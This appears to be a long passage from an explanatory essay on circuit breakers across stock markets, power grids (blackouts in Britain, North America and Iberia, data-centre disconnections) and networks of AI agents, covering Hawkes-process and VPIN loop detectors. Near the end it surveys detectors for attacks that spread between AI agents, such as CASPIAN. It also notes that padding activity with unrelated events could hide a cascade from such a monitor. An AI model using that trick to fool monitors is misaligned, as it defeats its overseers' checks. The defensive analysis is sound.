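Further study of the market-wide breaker won't settle much, because it has tripped on only five days. Single-stock bands trip far more often, so they allow better tests. Their width depends partly on a stock's price, so two similar stocks on either side of a price cut-off can have different bands. If the magnet effect is real, the stock with the narrower band should fall faster once both have fallen almost as far as that band allows. If both fall at the same speed, the effect is probably small.

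The overnight limit on futures offers another way to test whether sellers rush when they fear losing the chance to trade. A 5 percent fall reaches the limit at night, but during the day it is still two percentage points short of the first threshold. If sellers do rush, selling should speed up near 5 percent only at night. Researchers would have to allow for thinner trading at night and for the fact that futures at the limit can still trade at prices within it.

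Neither test would show whether investors are better off with a halt. To find out, regulators could randomly vary the length of pauses across comparable stocks and measure prices, trading costs and forced sales over the following days. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024), published 36 years after the first breaker, describes breakers as poorly understood and their best design as often unclear. The experiment would cost little compared with a crash, but exchanges would have to deliberately treat some customers differently.

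## Does disconnecting part of a power grid protect the rest?

A stock exchange can stop all trading for five minutes and then resume, but a power grid can't, because it stores very little electricity and generation has to match consumption from second to second. Grid operators therefore rely on disconnecting only part of the grid, such as a faulty line, a group of customers or a whole region, to keep the rest running. In Britain in 2019, cutting off about a million customers kept the power on for everyone else. In North America in 2003, and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, automatic disconnections meant to protect single lines and power stations spread the failure across whole regions.

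### Relays, load shedding and islands

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a threshold. It can act in less than a tenth of a second. Most relays protect one piece of equipment and use only local measurements, so they keep working when communications fail. But their settings rarely account for how opening the breaker will affect the rest of the grid.

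Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. The large generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If a power station fails, the others briefly cover the gap with the energy stored in their spinning rotors, which slows them down and lowers the frequency across the whole grid. Frequency is an unusually good trip condition because a cheap meter almost anywhere on the grid can show whether supply is short.

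The inertia constant measures how much energy the rotors hold. It is the number of seconds for which they could supply the grid's full output on their own. The frequency initially falls at

rate of fall = share of supply lost × normal frequency / (2 × inertia constant)

On a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing 10 percent of supply makes the frequency fall at 0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4), or about 0.6 Hz per second. The 2 is there because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so slowing it by one percent releases about two percent of its energy. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, where British load shedding begins, in about two seconds. With half the inertia, it takes about one second. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotors, so a grid that relies on them has less time unless their electronics respond quickly.

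Islanding splits a grid into separate parts, called islands, each with its own frequency. This stops a disturbance from crossing the boundary, but supply and demand then have to balance within each island. An island with 900 megawatts (MW) of generation and 1,000 MW of demand starts 10 percent short, which leaves about two seconds to add power or disconnect customers.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

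At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later. Power stations caused the main problem, according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the company that then ran the British grid. Turbine controllers at the Hornsea offshore wind farm reacted wrongly to the disturbance, and its output fell by 737 MW almost at once. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant also tripped, removing another 244 MW.

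Small generators on local networks then made the shortage worse. Many have protection that disconnects them when measurements suggest their part of the network has lost its link to the main grid. One type trips when the timing of the voltage shifts suddenly, and the lightning triggered enough of these to disconnect about 150 MW. Another trips when the frequency changes faster than a set rate, in this case 0.125 Hz per second. With the inertia ESO reports for that afternoon, losing Hornsea and the steam turbine alone would have made the frequency fall at about 0.117 Hz per second. Losing the extra 150 MW raised the rate to about 0.135 Hz per second, and roughly 350 MW more disconnected.

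This was a small escalating loop, since each generator that disconnected because the frequency was falling too fast made it fall faster. The loop didn't run away, because the first 1,131 MW of losses caused only about 350 MW more. That is a loop gain of roughly 0.3 if we treat the two losses as successive rounds.

ESO held reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW, including 472 MW of batteries. These reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, even though the total loss had reached 1,481 MW. The frequency had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped and removed another 210 MW. The frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic load shedding disconnected 931 MW of demand 76 seconds after the lightning. Operators brought on more generation, and the frequency was back at 50 Hz by 4:57 p.m.

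MacIver and colleagues (2021) note in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* that this was the first use of the scheme in eleven years. It worked, but not entirely as designed. The first of its nine stages should cut 5 percent of demand, according to UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, but it cut 3.2 percent. Some local networks also contain generators, and *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019), a British government report, notes that about 600 MW of small generation disconnected at the same point, through the scheme or by some other route. On that report's figures, the net reduction in demand on the grid was less than 400 MW.

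Customers were reconnected in an orderly way. Local network companies must wait for the grid operator's instruction before reconnecting customers, which prevents a rush of returning demand from pulling the frequency down again. The grid operator, ESO, gave the first instruction at 4:58 p.m., and all 1.15 million customers had power again by 5:37 p.m.

The trains took much longer to recover. About 60 trains of two related classes shut down because their own protection tripped when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although their specification required them to keep running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz. Load shedding had not cut their power. The fleet was partway through a software update, and drivers could not reset the protection on updated trains. Drivers restarted about half of the trains, which took around ten minutes each, and the rest had to wait for a technician with a laptop. Passengers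 had to leave 23 trains, train companies cancelled 371 services, and two of London's main stations closed for several hours.

Load shedding cut off some essential services directly. networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?* lists Newcastle airport, two hospitals, a water treatment works and some railway equipment. The scheme disconnects whole sections of a local network, so it can't spare a hospital unless someone has removed its section from the scheme beforehand.

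The British case is good evidence that load shedding can protect a grid. It also shows that false trips elsewhere can make load shedding necessary. If the 500 MW of small generators had not disconnected unnecessarily, the losses before load shedding would have been about 1,190 MW. The reserves had already coped with a loss of 1,481 MW, so the frequency would probably have stayed above 48.8 Hz.

### North America, 14 August 2003

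The blackout of August 2003 cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it began slowly in Ohio, where operators had lost their alarm system and several lines had failed after touching trees. At 4:05:57 p.m. a major line, Sammis-Star, tripped, and the failure began to spread by itself.

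The Sammis-Star line had no fault. It was fitted with an impedance relay, the most common protection for a transmission line. The relay divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio normally indicates a fault. But a heavy overload can also lower the ratio. If the current rises by 80 percent and the voltage sags by 10 percent, the ratio halves, as it might with a short circuit many miles away.

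Each relay of this kind covers three zones. Zone 1 reaches 80 percent of the way along the line and trips immediately. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and waits briefly before tripping. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and waits longer, as a backup in case a relay or breaker further away fails to act. Because zone 3 has to detect distant faults, it trips at a higher ratio than the other two, so an overload can reach its threshold first.

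Each trip then pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Suppose three parallel lines can carry 100 MW each and share a flow of 180 MW, so each carries 60 MW. If one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is still safe. If a second trips, the last line has to carry 180 MW, and its relay will probably disconnect it.

Zone 3 relays disconnected two more important lines in Ohio at about 4:09 p.m. Starting at 4:10:36 p.m., the failure spread through Michigan, Ontario and New York in under three minutes. By the end, more than 508 generating units had shut down, many of them to prevent damage from the abnormal frequency and voltage.

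The task force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" it. An overloaded line takes time to fail, because it heats up and sags until it touches something. One Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rated load. If the relays had tolerated the overloads, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to notice the problem and cut some demand. Instead, the relays disconnected the lines many minutes before they would have been damaged. This account is a reconstruction, not an experimental result, but the measured behaviour of the Ohio line supports it.

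Load shedding and islanding had mixed results that afternoon. Around Cleveland, automatic load shedding cut about 1,750 MW, but the area had lost most of its supply and this was too little. The frequency kept falling until the local power stations tripped too. New England and the Maritime provinces of Canada separated with enough generation to meet their demand, and most of that island kept its power. Grids to the south and west were mostly unaffected after the north-east separated. Splitting the grid protected only the areas that could balance their own supply and demand, and nobody had chosen the boundaries in advance. The task force found that the settings for lines, generators and load shedding had never been coordinated to limit a cascade.

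### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with too much voltage. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its findings in March 2026. The panel's two leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

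Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce it and raise the voltage, while generators can absorb it and lower the voltage. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage rises further, which may cause another generator to disconnect.

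| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out |
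| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France trips |

These losses grew at each step, and the time between them fell from 19 seconds to about one. Other generators disconnected too, so the ratio of each loss to the previous one doesn't measure the loop gain exactly, but the gain was clearly above 1.

Several weaknesses allowed the gain to get that high. Spain let the voltage on its main 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts in normal operation. Generators could switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, as Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, so the margin was about one percent at best. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants, which were supposed to control the voltage, absorbed less than the rules required. Many plants also had protection settings that broke the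 rules or didn't suit the grid.

Spain had equipment to lower the voltage, called shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Operators had to connect them manually, and at 12:32 about 58 percent of their capacity was in use. The automatic disconnections drove the voltage up before operators could connect the rest.

The defence plan's load shedding worked as designed, disconnecting pumps and then ordinary customers when the frequency fell, but by then high voltage had already caused more than 2,000 MW of generation to disconnect. ENTSO-E concluded that the plan was "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature". Spain and Portugal lost all their supply, and restoring power took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

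It is less clear whether load shedding made the blackout worse. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The Spanish government's investigation found that load shedding may have contributed to the voltage rise in this way, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that load shedding had worked correctly on the main grid, but said it lacked the information to judge what happened on local networks. Load shedding did not trigger the collapse, because it began after the largest early losses. It may have sped up a collapse already under way, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much.

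The plan was designed to detect the wrong symptom, and so was the official scale for classifying incidents. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a post on a Spanish legal blog that reproduces part of the full report, records that the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this high voltage did not qualify, although it was one of the causes of the blackout. The panel recommends updating defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

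During the Iberian outage, disconnecting the lines to France protected neighbouring grids. Power Magazine reports that the lines tripped on out-of-step protection, which separates two grids once their generators no longer turn together. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe. Only a small area of France near the border lost power, and only briefly.

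### Data centres that leave together

In Northern Virginia, data centres' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid on the evening of 10 July 2024, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, the organisation that writes reliability standards for North American grids.

A lightning arrester failed on a transmission line. Most line faults are temporary, so the controls automatically tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so it recurred with each attempt. The two ends made their first attempt together and the others separately, so there were six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Relays cleared each one in less than 0.07 seconds, but the voltage nearby dropped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal each time.

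When the grid voltage dips, a data centre usually switches to batteries for an instant and returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many sites also had a control that, after three dips within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. In the presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you’re out".

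| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that some 60 data centres disconnected during the event. This was herding without communication, because many owners had installed a similar rule and their sites all received the same voltage. The rule is sensible for each owner, since repeated dips may mean worse is coming. A limit of five dips a minute instead of three would have kept these sites connected, as would longer pauses between attempts to reconnect the line. NERC advises grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they set those pauses.

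Losing demand raises both frequency and voltage, the opposite of losing a power station. In 2024 the rise was small, with frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it.

A larger event two years later came closer to a loop. On 22 July 2026, another line fault in Virginia led to the loss of about 3,800 MW, the largest such event that the regional grid operator, PJM, has experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's sequence of events and preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. A first group of data centres, with 2,970 MW of demand, switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW to leave the grid 67 seconds later. The second loss was about 37 percent of the first, so the disturbance was shrinking. Dominion's timeline also shows an attempt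 to reconnect the line ten seconds before the second loss, so dip counters may also have contributed.

Grid operators coped easily both times. In 2026 they restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. But the amount lost had more than doubled in two years, and the 2026 event involved a feedback that NERC did not describe in the 2024 one. These losses are also hard to measure because they happen behind the customer's meter. PJM puts the loss in a similar event in February 2025 at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

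### New rules for large loads

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the operating committee of the grid operator PJM, said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". The obvious remedy is to require them to stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. Wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 PJM and its members agreed voluntary ride-through guidelines for them.

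On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026. NERC's draft would require sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections to register. The first standards should cover connection requirements and the data that grid planners need to model how a site behaves during a fault. They won't include the rule most relevant to the Virginia events, a minimum for ride-through, which Wharton expects in 2027. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has been preparing its own ride-through requirements for large electronic loads.

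Texas has also legislated on the opposite problem, a shortage of power. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new sites of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows them to be disconnected during emergency load shedding, and the grid operator can call on their backup generators in an emergency. Moving a data centre to backup power on the operator's instruction is physically much the same as what happened in Virginia, except that the operator chooses when it happens and how much demand leaves the grid. The law therefore complements ride-through rules, which keep sites from disconnecting on their own.

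A ride-through rule transfers some risk to the data centre. Its owner installed the protection to keep servers and cooling equipment safe from bad voltage, and a site that must stay connected through more dips may need better power supplies. NERC (2026), which also reviews cryptocurrency mines that reduce their demand during voltage dips, lists cooling systems among the technical considerations. The cost seems modest next to that of a regional blackout, but it falls on the data centre's owner rather than on the grid's other users.

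### Where AI acts on the grid

AI's most visible effect on power grids is its demand for electricity. NERC's draft definition of a computing site explicitly includes the training and running of AI models. But the devices that disconnected the Virginia data centres were simple voltage monitors and counters, and the relays of 2003 and the overvoltage protection of 2025 also followed fixed rules. These cases are evidence about automatic protection in general, but they provide little evidence about how AI systems would behave if they replaced it.

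Batteries could cause a similar imbalance more directly. Owners already use software, such as Tesla's Autobidder, to forecast prices and decide when to charge or discharge batteries. Suppose 100 batteries of 20 MW each are charging at full power, and similar forecasts lead them all to switch to discharging at full power at the same moment. The grid's balance would shift by 4,000 MW, slightly more than in Virginia in 2026, even though each battery stayed within its own limit. Market schedules and limits on how fast output may change would normally spread the shift over several minutes, so the danger depends on how tightly grid operators set those limits.

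Controlling the grid itself is the most sensitive use of AI. France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions in which AI programs learn to operate simulated grids, for example by rerouting power around an overloaded line. Such a program might prevent a cascade like the one in 2003 by acting in the minutes before a line sags. But if neighbouring operators ran these programs separately, each might push power onto the other's lines, and the small-gain condition would be as hard to guarantee as it is for trading programs.

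After each large disturbance, operators could record how much demand, generation and battery output changed in each successive wave. This would help show whether grids need new breakers for AI. In Virginia the second wave was a little over a third the size of the first. If that ratio rises towards 1 as more data centres connect, a local fault could start a runaway loop, and the case for a shared limit would be strong. If it falls once ride-through rules take effect, better settings on existing equipment are probably enough.

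An operator could test batteries by running copies of their owners' bidding software together in a simulated grid and feeding them all the same price shock or false forecast. This would show whether their combined response fails to meet the existing trip conditions, as the rising voltage did in Spain. The case for a fast automatic response to high voltage doesn't depend on AI. Spain needed one in 2025, when the only quick response was to disconnect the generators that were holding the voltage down.

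## Can a dangerous loop be told apart from ordinary fast activity?

A circuit breaker works poorly if its trip condition doesn't match the danger. Spain's load shedding in 2025 responded to low frequency when the danger was high voltage, and the American trading halts of March 2020 responded to a fall in prices that may not have been a loop. Researchers have tried to build detectors for the loop itself, first in markets and more recently among AI agents. In tests, the best detectors catch most dangerous cascades but produce too many false alarms to justify halting a whole market or platform on their evidence alone.

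### Why price, volume and speed mislead

A breaker with a price or volume threshold responds to damage rather than its cause, so a loop has to do some harm before the breaker trips. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but causes more false trips.

Speed is also a poor guide. The two booksellers' loop grew out of control at one round a day. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found fast exchanges that soon died out in the first week of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Half of all replies to comments arrived within 4.55 seconds, but fewer than one comment in ten received any reply. A post drew 5.57 direct replies on average, each of those drew about 0.15, and each reply at the next level drew 0.008. A breaker that tripped on fast replies would have halted conversations that were about to end anyway.

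The booksellers' loop was dangerous because each price rise led to a larger one, whereas most Moltbook comments led to no further events. To catch a loop before it does damage, a detector therefore has to estimate how many further events each event triggers.

### The Hawkes process

The usual tool for this is the Hawkes process, a statistical model that researchers first applied to earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides the rate of events into two parts:

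event rate now = background rate + after-effects of all past events

In a market, the background rate represents outside causes such as news. Each event also raises the rate by an amount that fades with time. Adding up this increase over time gives the branching ratio, *n*, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. It plays the same role as loop gain.

One outside event triggers *n* others on average, those trigger *n*² more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, including the first event, is

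1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *n*)

A cascade averages 2 events at a branching ratio (*n*) of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At 1 or above, the average has no limit. The branching ratio also equals the share of events triggered by earlier ones, so at 0.99 only one event in a hundred has an outside cause.

Counting events can't reveal any of this. Suppose one market has five outside events a minute and a branching ratio of 0.5, while another has one outside event a minute and a branching ratio of 0.9. Both average ten events a minute. If the branching ratio rises by 0.05 in each, the first market goes to about 11 events a minute and the second to 20. The model can distinguish them beforehand because events in the second market arrive in tighter and longer clusters.

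### Estimates from the futures market

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to 24 million price changes in E-mini futures, the contracts at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. They estimated the branching ratio in windows of 10 to 30 minutes from 1998 to 2010. It rose from about 0.3 at the start to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onwards, which they attributed to automated trading. Shuffling the times of each day's price changes, without changing their number, produced much lower estimates, so the method was measuring more than how busy the market was.

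They also compared two afternoons when American shares fell. On 27 April 2010, the fall followed a rating agency's downgrade of Greek and Portuguese debt, and the branching ratio stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, the price drop and trading volume were similar, but the branching ratio rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. By the formula above, the average cascade grew from fewer than 4 events to 20. The branching ratio distinguished the two days, as a breaker would need to do, but the comparison covers only one day of each kind.

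The evidence of advance warning is weaker. Filimonov and Sornette report that the estimate was already abnormal at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large selling program began. They call an estimate abnormal if it is above the level that 95 percent of estimates stay below. They made one every five minutes, so about four would normally exceed that level in a trading day of six and three-quarter hours.

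Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, who worked at an investment firm, dispute the long-term rise in the branching ratio in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that an event's after-effects fade quickly. Hardiman and colleagues found that these effects fade slowly enough for an event to trigger others hours or days later, which a 30-minute window misses. Once they allowed for these late effects, the branching ratio was close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011.

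To explain the difference, they generated artificial data with a branching ratio of exactly 1 throughout, changing only how soon reactions began, to match the real market's increasing speed. When they applied the earlier method to this data, it gave a ratio well below 1 that rose steadily from 1998, much as Filimonov and Sornette had reported. On this account, faster trading moved more of the after-effects inside the method's window without increasing their total.

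If Hardiman and colleagues are right, a breaker can't use a fixed limit on the full branching ratio, because the ratio is near 1 on ordinary days too. A sudden jump in short-term triggering might still be a useful warning, but they reserved judgement on that. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) notes that Filimonov and Sornette later examined the pitfalls of estimating the ratio when after-effects fade slowly, and describes a continuing debate over the best method.

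Even with a good method, small errors matter most when the estimate is near 1. Filimonov and Sornette put the typical error for 2010 at between 0.005 and 0.015. With an estimate of 0.95 and an error of 0.015 either way, the average cascade could be from 15 to 29 events long. With an estimate of 0.99, the same error means the cascade might never end.

### The dispute over VPIN

A different measure, VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading), became much better known after the flash crash. Some traders make their living by offering to buy and sell all day, and they lose money when the people on the other side know more than they do. If orders become very one-sided, these traders may withdraw and leave the market without buyers. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) proposed VPIN as a measure of this danger in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*.

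VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume, for example 40,000 E-mini contracts, or about a fiftieth of a normal day's volume. For each bucket, it estimates how many contracts buyers and sellers initiated, then divides the difference by the total. A bucket with 26,000 bought and 14,000 sold scores 0.3. VPIN is the average score of recent buckets, and it updates faster when trading is heavy because the buckets fill faster. Easley and colleagues concluded that it had measured a growing imbalance in the hours and days before the crash, and later wrote that it had reached a record high just beforehand.

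Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from complete trade data and found that it reached its record high only after the crash. Just before the crash, it was about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or roughly once a month. Some of those days may also have been dangerous, since the period includes the 2008 financial crisis, but none had a flash crash.

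They also found that the way VPIN is calculated makes it rise with trading volume. The original method labelled all the trades in a minute as buying if the price had risen and as selling if it had fallen. Suppose buyers and sellers are evenly matched, so each minute's label is like a coin toss. At 2,000 contracts a minute, a bucket of 40,000 contracts covers 20 minutes, whose labels mostly cancel out, and the average score is about 0.18. At 20,000 contracts a minute, the bucket covers only two minutes and the average score nearly triples to 0.5, even though the balance between buyers and sellers hasn't changed.

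When Andersen and Bondarenko labelled blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, the measure's link with volume almost disappeared. This version rose before the crash but didn't reach an extreme level.

The two sides never agreed. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) introduced a new way of labelling trades and found that VPIN was a useful indicator of short-term volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko tested that version too and found that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported the measure. Andersen and Bondarenko answered in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) that VPIN did not improve volatility forecasts that already took current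 volume and volatility into account.

The critics have the better case on using VPIN to trigger a circuit breaker. VPIN may well contain some information about market conditions, but a breaker set at its pre-crash level would have tripped on 26 earlier days. Easley and colleagues had also applied for a patent on the method and proposed a futures contract based on it, so they had an interest in its success.

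### Why most halts could be false

When a detector looks constantly for something rare, a high share of its alarms will normally be false. Suppose a detector tests a round-the-clock market once a second and gives a false alarm only once in a million tests. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so it gives about 32 false alarms a year. If there are also five dangerous loops a year and it catches them all, only 5 of the 37 or so halts it triggers are justified, or about one in seven.

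The result depends on how often the detector runs as well as on how accurate it is.

| Testing schedule | False alarms per test | False trips a year | Share of halts justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second, all year | 1 in a million | 32 | 14 percent |
| Every second, American share-trading hours only | 1 in a million | 6 | 46 percent |
| Every second, all year | 1 in 10 million | 3 | 61 percent |
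| Every minute, all year | 1 in a million | 0.5 | 90 percent |

The fastest loops would do their damage between tests run once a minute, even though that interval looks best in the table. A stricter test usually misses more real loops. In practice, neighbouring seconds resemble each other, so false alarms come in bunches and cause fewer separate halts than the table suggests.

Adding a second detector helps less than it might seem, because the same activity can trigger false alarms in both. If their errors are unrelated and each gives a false alarm once in a thousand tests, both will do so on the same test once in a million. Two detectors that both react to heavy trading will often give false alarms together.

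If one halt in seven is justified, halting is worthwhile when stopping a real loop prevents more than about seven times the harm a halt causes. A five-second pause or a small rise in fees might easily meet that condition, but closing a payment system for an afternoon probably wouldn't.

### Missing data and moving targets

A version of the Hawkes process that covers many participants can estimate whose activity triggers activity by others. *HawkesLLM* (2026), for example, uses one in simulations of text written by AI agents to estimate how much activity at one point in a network raises the future rate of activity at another. The calculation needs the events from every participant, and often nobody has all of them.

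Suppose 100 equal firms run agents that respond to one another, with an overall branching ratio of 0.95. One order leads to an average of 19 more, but the firm that placed it generates an average of only 0.19 of those orders, so its own log shows almost nothing unusual. If the firms pool their logs, they also need accurate clocks. When agents react within a millisecond and two firms' clocks differ by five milliseconds, a reaction can appear in the record before its cause.

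Activity can grow rapidly without a loop. One order might prompt three at another firm, and those might prompt nine at a third, which sends nothing back. Activity grows ninefold in two steps, then stops by itself. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, describes a 50-hour project that simulated systems with this kind of temporary amplification. As the amplification grew, a standard early-warning detector raised alarms even though the systems had not become less stable, and giving it more data made the problem worse.

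Those early-warning methods rely on disturbances dying out more slowly as the gain approaches 1. At a gain of 0.5, a disturbance shrinks below 1 percent of its original size in 7 rounds. At 0.9 it takes 44 rounds, and at 0.99 about 460. A monitor needs time to measure this slowing. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper on populations of agents, calculates that the warning is useful only if conditions change slowly compared with the recovery time. Warning is therefore hardest when people are adopting new agents fastest. The number of agents the monitor can sample also limits its accuracy.

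A breaker that compares activity with a recent average can miss very slow escalation, just as the moving price bands on single stocks can miss a slow slide. A breaker with a fixed baseline would catch it, but would also trip when a business was simply growing.

Participants may also change their behaviour in response to the detector. An attacker could mix in unrelated activity to hide a cascade. If earlier events triggered 95 of every 100 events, the branching ratio is 0.95, but adding 100 random events for every original 100 lowers the estimate to 0.475. This would be expensive in a market, because the extra orders would have to move prices. Among agents that exchange free messages, it might cost almost nothing. Easley and colleagues wanted traders to use VPIN to manage their risks, but if many honest traders withdrew whenever it rose, the warning could produce a rush like the magnet effect.

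### When there is no price to watch

When agents communicate in ordinary language, there is no obvious number to measure. An error can pass from one agent to the next as a plausible sentence, and Reid and colleagues note that free-form messages give errors more ways to go undetected than structured data would. They cite a study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

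Even when something can be counted, the count may not show whether a cascade is justified. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues gave populations of AI agents the titles of 48 new songs. Each agent chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. The experiment covered 13 models and more than 168,000 agents.

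When agents could see the counts, small early leads grew into large ones, and different songs won in different runs. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 of 720 agents predicted later success better than the songs' own appeal did in all 13 models. By the time a favourite was obvious, the cascade was well under way. An operator couldn't rely on it to correct itself either, because later recommendations didn't reliably move back towards the songs that agents preferred on their own.

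Hashemi and colleagues could recognise these cascades only because they had also run a population that never saw the counts. An operator could do the same by preventing a small group of agents from seeing the others' choices, and tripping the breaker when the two groups' choices diverged too much. This should work for repeated tasks such as rating products. It would be much harder for a negotiation, where an agent has nothing to do without the other side.

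### Detectors for AI agents

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results for a live detector. The detector monitors four channels through which agents can influence one another: messages, shared memory, the output of tools, and the way programs run. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It raises an alarm when influence is growing, spreading across channels or agents, and becoming harder to separate into independent streams. A strong signal can trigger the alarm at once, while a weaker one must persist for several turns.

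The researchers tested it on 727 scenarios, of which 558 contained an attack meant to spread between agents. They set each detector to give false alarms in 5 percent of harmless runs, then compared how many attacks each one caught. The results below are for AutoGen, a widely used framework for building teams of agents.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 86.8 percent | 79.2 percent |
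| BlindGuard, which analyses the network of messages | 64.5 percent | 52.1 percent |
| A language model reading the last ten turns | 61.2 percent | 44.1 percent |
| A language model reading the last five turns | 52.8 percent | 33.6 percent |
| PromptGuard 2, which checks single messages | 28.4 percent | 19.8 percent |

CASPIAN's results were weaker on other frameworks. For one in which agents debate, the paper reports an overall detection rate of 84.2 percent but only about 72 to 76 percent for each type of attack, so the lower figures are a safer guide. CASPIAN caught an average of 79 percent across all the frameworks. It caught 61 percent with access to messages alone, which is closer to what a platform could expect if its members kept their agents' memory and tools private.

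The length of the observation period matters here, as it does in markets. When CASPIAN confirmed weak signals over a fixed ten turns instead of three, it caught more attacks overall but fewer within five turns. Letting the period vary with the strength of the signal caught more attacks both overall and within five turns.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is far too high for an automatic halt. If one run in a thousand contains a cascade, then 100,000 runs contain 100, of which CASPIAN would catch about 87. It would also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. The test included only 169 harmless scenarios. It would take about three million, all without an alarm, to show with reasonable confidence that a detector raises a false alarm in fewer than one in a million harmless runs. Simulations could supply that many tests, but *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic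 Networks?* (2026) found that simulated agents tend to respond too readily, which may inflate activity across a network. A threshold set in such a simulation could be wrong for real agents, since most of those on Moltbook barely replied.

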